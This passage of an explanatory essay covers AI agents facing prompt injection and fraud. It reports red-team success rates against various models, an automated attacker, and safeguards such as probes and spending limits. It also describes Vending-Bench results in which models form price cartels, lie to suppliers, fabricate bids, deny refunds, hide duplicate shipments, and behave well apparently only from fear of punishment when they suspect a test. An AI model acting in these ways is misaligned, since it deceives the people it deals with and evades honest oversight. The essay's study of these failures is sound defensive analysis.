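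AI models that are good at finding flaws raise the same problem. Anthropic points out that the first large-scale fuzzers helped attackers, but that fuzzing is now an essential defence. It expects strong language models to become essential to defence too, though it accepts that attackers may benefit more at first. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. Those organisations could then test their software with a stronger model than most criminals had. Testing with such a model is better than using any substitute for a strong attacker, but the advantage lasts only until someone else has an equally good model.

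### What testers can claim

Suppose the shop now hires five testers for two weeks and gives them the agent's instructions and a frozen copy to practise on. They send 20,000 messages and spend $30,000, and none of them gets a discount the shop hadn't promised. The owners can conclude that no attacker with this access and this budget succeeded, but not that nobody can cheat the agent.

The result is still useful, since a thief with similar skills who hopes to make a few hundred dollars will probably fail or give up. But the owners should publish the test conditions with the result, because they haven't tested against a thief with a newer model or $300,000 to spend.

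## Do stronger models or adversarial training remove the flaws, and at what cost?

More capable models are to some extent harder to exploit, so a thief with a newer model is less of a threat if the shop's agent runs on a newer model too. Replacing the model is also much easier than looking for its flaws one at a time.

### Size and reasoning time

In 2024 Nikolaus Howe and colleagues tested how well language models with up to 12 billion weights could classify texts, for instance as spam or not, while an automated attacker altered the texts to cause mistakes. Larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably, and all of them remained easy to fool without adversarial training. Adversarial training improved robustness using less computing power than extra size did, and larger models learned more from it. But when attackers also got more computing power, they kept up with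 the defenders in some settings and gained on them in others.

Those models are tiny by today's standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports newer figures, from 1,130 prompt injections that tend to work on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, and 30.4% and 43.9% against the other two, Terra and Luna. That fits the idea that capability helps. But the chance against the older GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, so a new generation brought almost no improvement. The chance against Opus 5 was 2.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as offered to the public, with any safeguards their companies include.

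In another of Anthropic's tests, the agent browsed web pages that contained attacks. Without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, a more capable model. So capability can't be a model's main protection against hidden instructions, and how its developer trained it probably matters more.

Letting models reason for longer might also help. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that this made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, even without adversarial training for the tested tasks. In many tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero. The exceptions included requests where the rules were ambiguous, which longer reasoning doesn't resolve.

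In Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 7.03% when the model worked on code, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% when the model browsed the web.

### Why a safer model may leave its owner no safer

In 2025 Alexander Panfilov and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 attacker-target pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The difference in capability therefore predicted the result better than the target's capability alone.

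A made-up formula shows what this means for an owner who upgrades:

odds of a successful attack = 2^(attacker's skill − target's skill)

If the thief's model and the owner's model are equally skilled, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. If the owner installs a model with five more points of skill, the odds fall to 1 to 32, a success rate of about 3%. An owner who tests the new model against the old attacker will correctly measure this improvement, but the rate returns to 50% if the thief rents the new model too. KataGo's defences similarly held against old adversaries but lost to newly trained ones.

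In May, Anthropic found that Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, could no longer find any successful attacks on its latest models in coding tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the two companies then trained a stronger version of Shade against older models. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the new version broke Opus 4.7 in 60% of the scenarios and Opus 4.8 in 57.5%, even with reasoning turned on. Only Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, resisted every attempt.

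In the same test two months later, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 23 to 13. But this version of Shade had been trained against models that were by then two or more versions old, which may explain some of the improvement. A version trained against Opus 5 would be a better test. On the other hand, Anthropic points out that Shade practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's set-up, and they risk detection each time they try.

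The 0.56% is also an average over very unequal scenarios. If every attempt had the same chance of working, the share of scenarios with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 67%

The actual share was 13 in 40, or about 33%. So Opus 5 resisted all 200 attempts in most scenarios and was weaker than its average in the rest. An attacker who learns which tasks are weak can target only those.

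The race between attacker and target doesn't apply to every flaw. If the till cannot sell below cost, a cleverer attacker still cannot buy below cost by talking to it. The formula better describes attacks that depend on persuasion, where the target has to judge what the attacker writes.

### The model that learned to deal with swindlers

Developers can also train a model specifically to deal with people who try to cheat it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, then left the training out of the next version. An independent tester measured both models in the same simulated shop.

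The simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Under its instructions, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts.

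Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but removed this training for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had inadvertently contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty. Andon Labs had seen this misbehaviour in its tests, where Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

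Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the new model, and price-fixing was the only one of the old offences left, though less frequent. But Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

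Learning to resist cheats may make a model dishonest because a model that practises against liars, and is rewarded for the money it keeps, is also rewarded whenever it lies back successfully. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) makes a related argument, that models misbehave if their training rewards it and then find ways to rationalize what they did. The price-fixing probably has other causes too, since it outlasted the training. In a separate pricing game with three to eight Claude agents, Anthropic found that agents told to maximize their own profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they couldn't communicate, they matched each other's prices to the penny.

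The improvement in Opus 4.8's conduct may not hold where the model expects no punishment. When it refused to collude, it seemed to Andon Labs to be afraid of the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, and sometimes wondered what punishment the simulation might contain.

### How much of the loss came from the missing training?

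Opus 4.8 also made much less money, but the size of the difference depends on how much the models reasoned. These are the final balances that Anthropic reports for two settings:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 ended with 27% as much money as Opus 4.7, and at High with 73%. Andon Labs hypothesizes that Opus 4.8 did worse at Max because it lost useful details when it condensed its working memory. It wrote about five times as much reasoning at Max as at High, so its memory filled sooner and had to be condensed more than twice as often. If the lost details included which suppliers had cheated it, Opus 4.8 paid some of the money to swindlers because it had forgotten what they did, rather than because it trusted them.

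Some of Opus 4.8's other mistakes didn't involve swindlers. It left the machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run. In a version of the game with competitors, it priced a Coke well above theirs and didn't lower the price when sales stopped. The training that Opus 4.8 lacked had covered ordinary business skills as well as resistance to cheats, and the two models differ in other ways too. A clean comparison would need two copies of one model, differing only in whether they had practised against cheats.

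Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to hidden instructions. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.34% for Opus 4.7 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in the coding test, and from 0.46% to 7.14% in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen. With safeguards, the rates in the computer test were 0.61% for Opus 4.7 and 5.11% for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says that its safeguards close the gap in practice. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, and considers the model's coding results a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms. These figures don't show whether the increase is related to the missing business training.

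### Later models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that resisting swindlers does not always require dishonesty, since the models that did best in the shop were not the ones that behaved worst. The table combines the paper's results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
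| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games with competitors |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused to collude, but lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds |
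| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 at High, $2,992 at Max | Some price-fixing |

The model that earned the most never lied, which is good evidence that a model can handle dishonest suppliers without becoming dishonest. GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, did lie, and it earned almost as much at an eighth of the running cost. The balances have wide margins of error, about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so its small lead over Opus 4.7 means little. They also measure success at running a whole business, and only the comparison here between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 shows how much money went to swindlers.

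Anthropic hasn't yet managed to combine the two in its Opus models. Opus 5 earned far more than Opus 4.8, was much harder to attack with hidden instructions, and was Anthropic's most aligned model to date by the company's own automated audit. Yet in the shop it returned to price-fixing, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated bids from suppliers.

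Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still invented prices. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true price or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so memory errors don't explain these cases.

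### The cost of distrust

An agent can also lose money by being too suspicious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, because the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers. But it mostly doubted whether the people it dealt with were real, so the case is only loosely comparable to a shopkeeper's fear of fraud.

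Anthropic's "hidden profile" test, the companion to the one with the lying scout, shows more directly how a group makes worse decisions when its members ignore someone who is telling the truth. The groups chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and the facts that everyone knew favoured the worse one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, but groups of every model except Mythos 5 did so less than half the time. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in the same way. They discuss what everyone already knows, and whoever knows something else either doesn't mention it or gives way once the others seem to agree.

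A lone truthful member looks much like a lone liar to the rest of the group, because both contradict everyone else. Anthropic concludes that simply making members more suspicious would stop them from believing liars but make them more likely to dismiss a truthful member.

The shop has such a dial. Suppose its agent now gives each discount claim a suspicion score. Honest claims average 0 and false ones average 2, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent rejects every claim above 2, it turns away 2.3% of honest customers and catches half of the cheats. If it rejects everything above 1, it turns away 16% of honest customers and catches 84% of the cheats. Say that turning away an honest customer costs $10 and paying a cheat costs $90. For every 1,000 claims, the shop then loses about:

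| False claims among 1,000 | Reject above 2 | Reject above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $680 | $1,710 |
| 100 | $4,700 | $2,860 |

The strict setting is better only when cheats are common, so a shop that has had only honest customers for a year is right to be lenient. The lenient setting becomes a problem if cheats arrive and nobody changes it.

A better judge could avoid much of this trade-off. If the agent learned to notice more signs of fraud, so that false claims averaged 4, it could reject everything above 2 and catch 98% of the cheats while turning away only 2.3% of honest customers. Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests, which suggests that it is a better judge, not just a more suspicious one. But a cheat who can see which claims succeed will make later claims look more honest, and the average score of false claims will start to fall again.

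### Limits outside the model

People aren't especially good at detecting lies either. Anthropic points out that markets, courts and reputations change what people gain by lying, but don't make anyone a better judge of truth. AI agents mostly negotiate without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to. Their owners can supply some of these protections, and can also limit what a deceived agent is able to do.

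Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, auto mode, uses detectors called probes to look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and a separate program to block actions that look dangerous. Without auto mode, attackers in the browsing test who had ten attempts per scenario broke Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios, Mythos 5 in 71 and Opus 5 in 11. With auto mode on, they broke Opus 4.8 in one scenario and the other two in none. In this test, adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 therefore prevented attacks in more scenarios than switching to Opus 5 without them.

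Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with them breaking about 2% of scenarios like these. A persistent attacker who studied auto mode might do better. Probes without the second layer were less dependable. In the coding test, they cut the number of scenarios in which attackers broke Opus 5 from 13 to 4, but for Mythos 5 the number rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance.

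A spending limit works even when the model doesn't recognise an attack. If Opus 4.8 had needed a person's approval to pay any supplier more than $200 before its first delivery, it could not have sent $9,000 for a membership without that approval. But twenty fraudulent suppliers could still have taken $200 each, so the owner needs an overall limit too. A low limit also has the same drawback as Fable 5.2's caution, because small orders don't get wholesale prices.

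Reputation lets honest suppliers earn larger orders. Suppose a supplier makes $50 a month from the agent and could steal $400 by taking one payment and delivering nothing. If it expects to keep selling to the agent for a year, honesty is worth $600, so it will deliver. If it plans to close next month, honesty is worth only $50, so a good record is poor protection against a supplier that is about to close. Reputation also fails if a cheat can return under a new name at no cost, as the attackers with fake accounts did on Microsoft's platform. The agent then has to start all new suppliers, even honest ones, with small orders.

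A reversible payment reduces what a thief can gain. If a payment service holds the money until the goods arrive, a supplier can't profit by never sending them, though it can still overcharge. The risk then moves to the supplier, who has to trust the buyer to admit that the goods arrived. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so suppliers would have good reason to want protection from AI buyers.

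None of these arrangements helps much when the agent gives away information instead of money. Nobody can reverse the disclosure of a customer's medical record, and it's hard to limit disclosures the way an owner can limit spending. The owner can deny the agent access to such records, but then the agent can't use them to help the customer.
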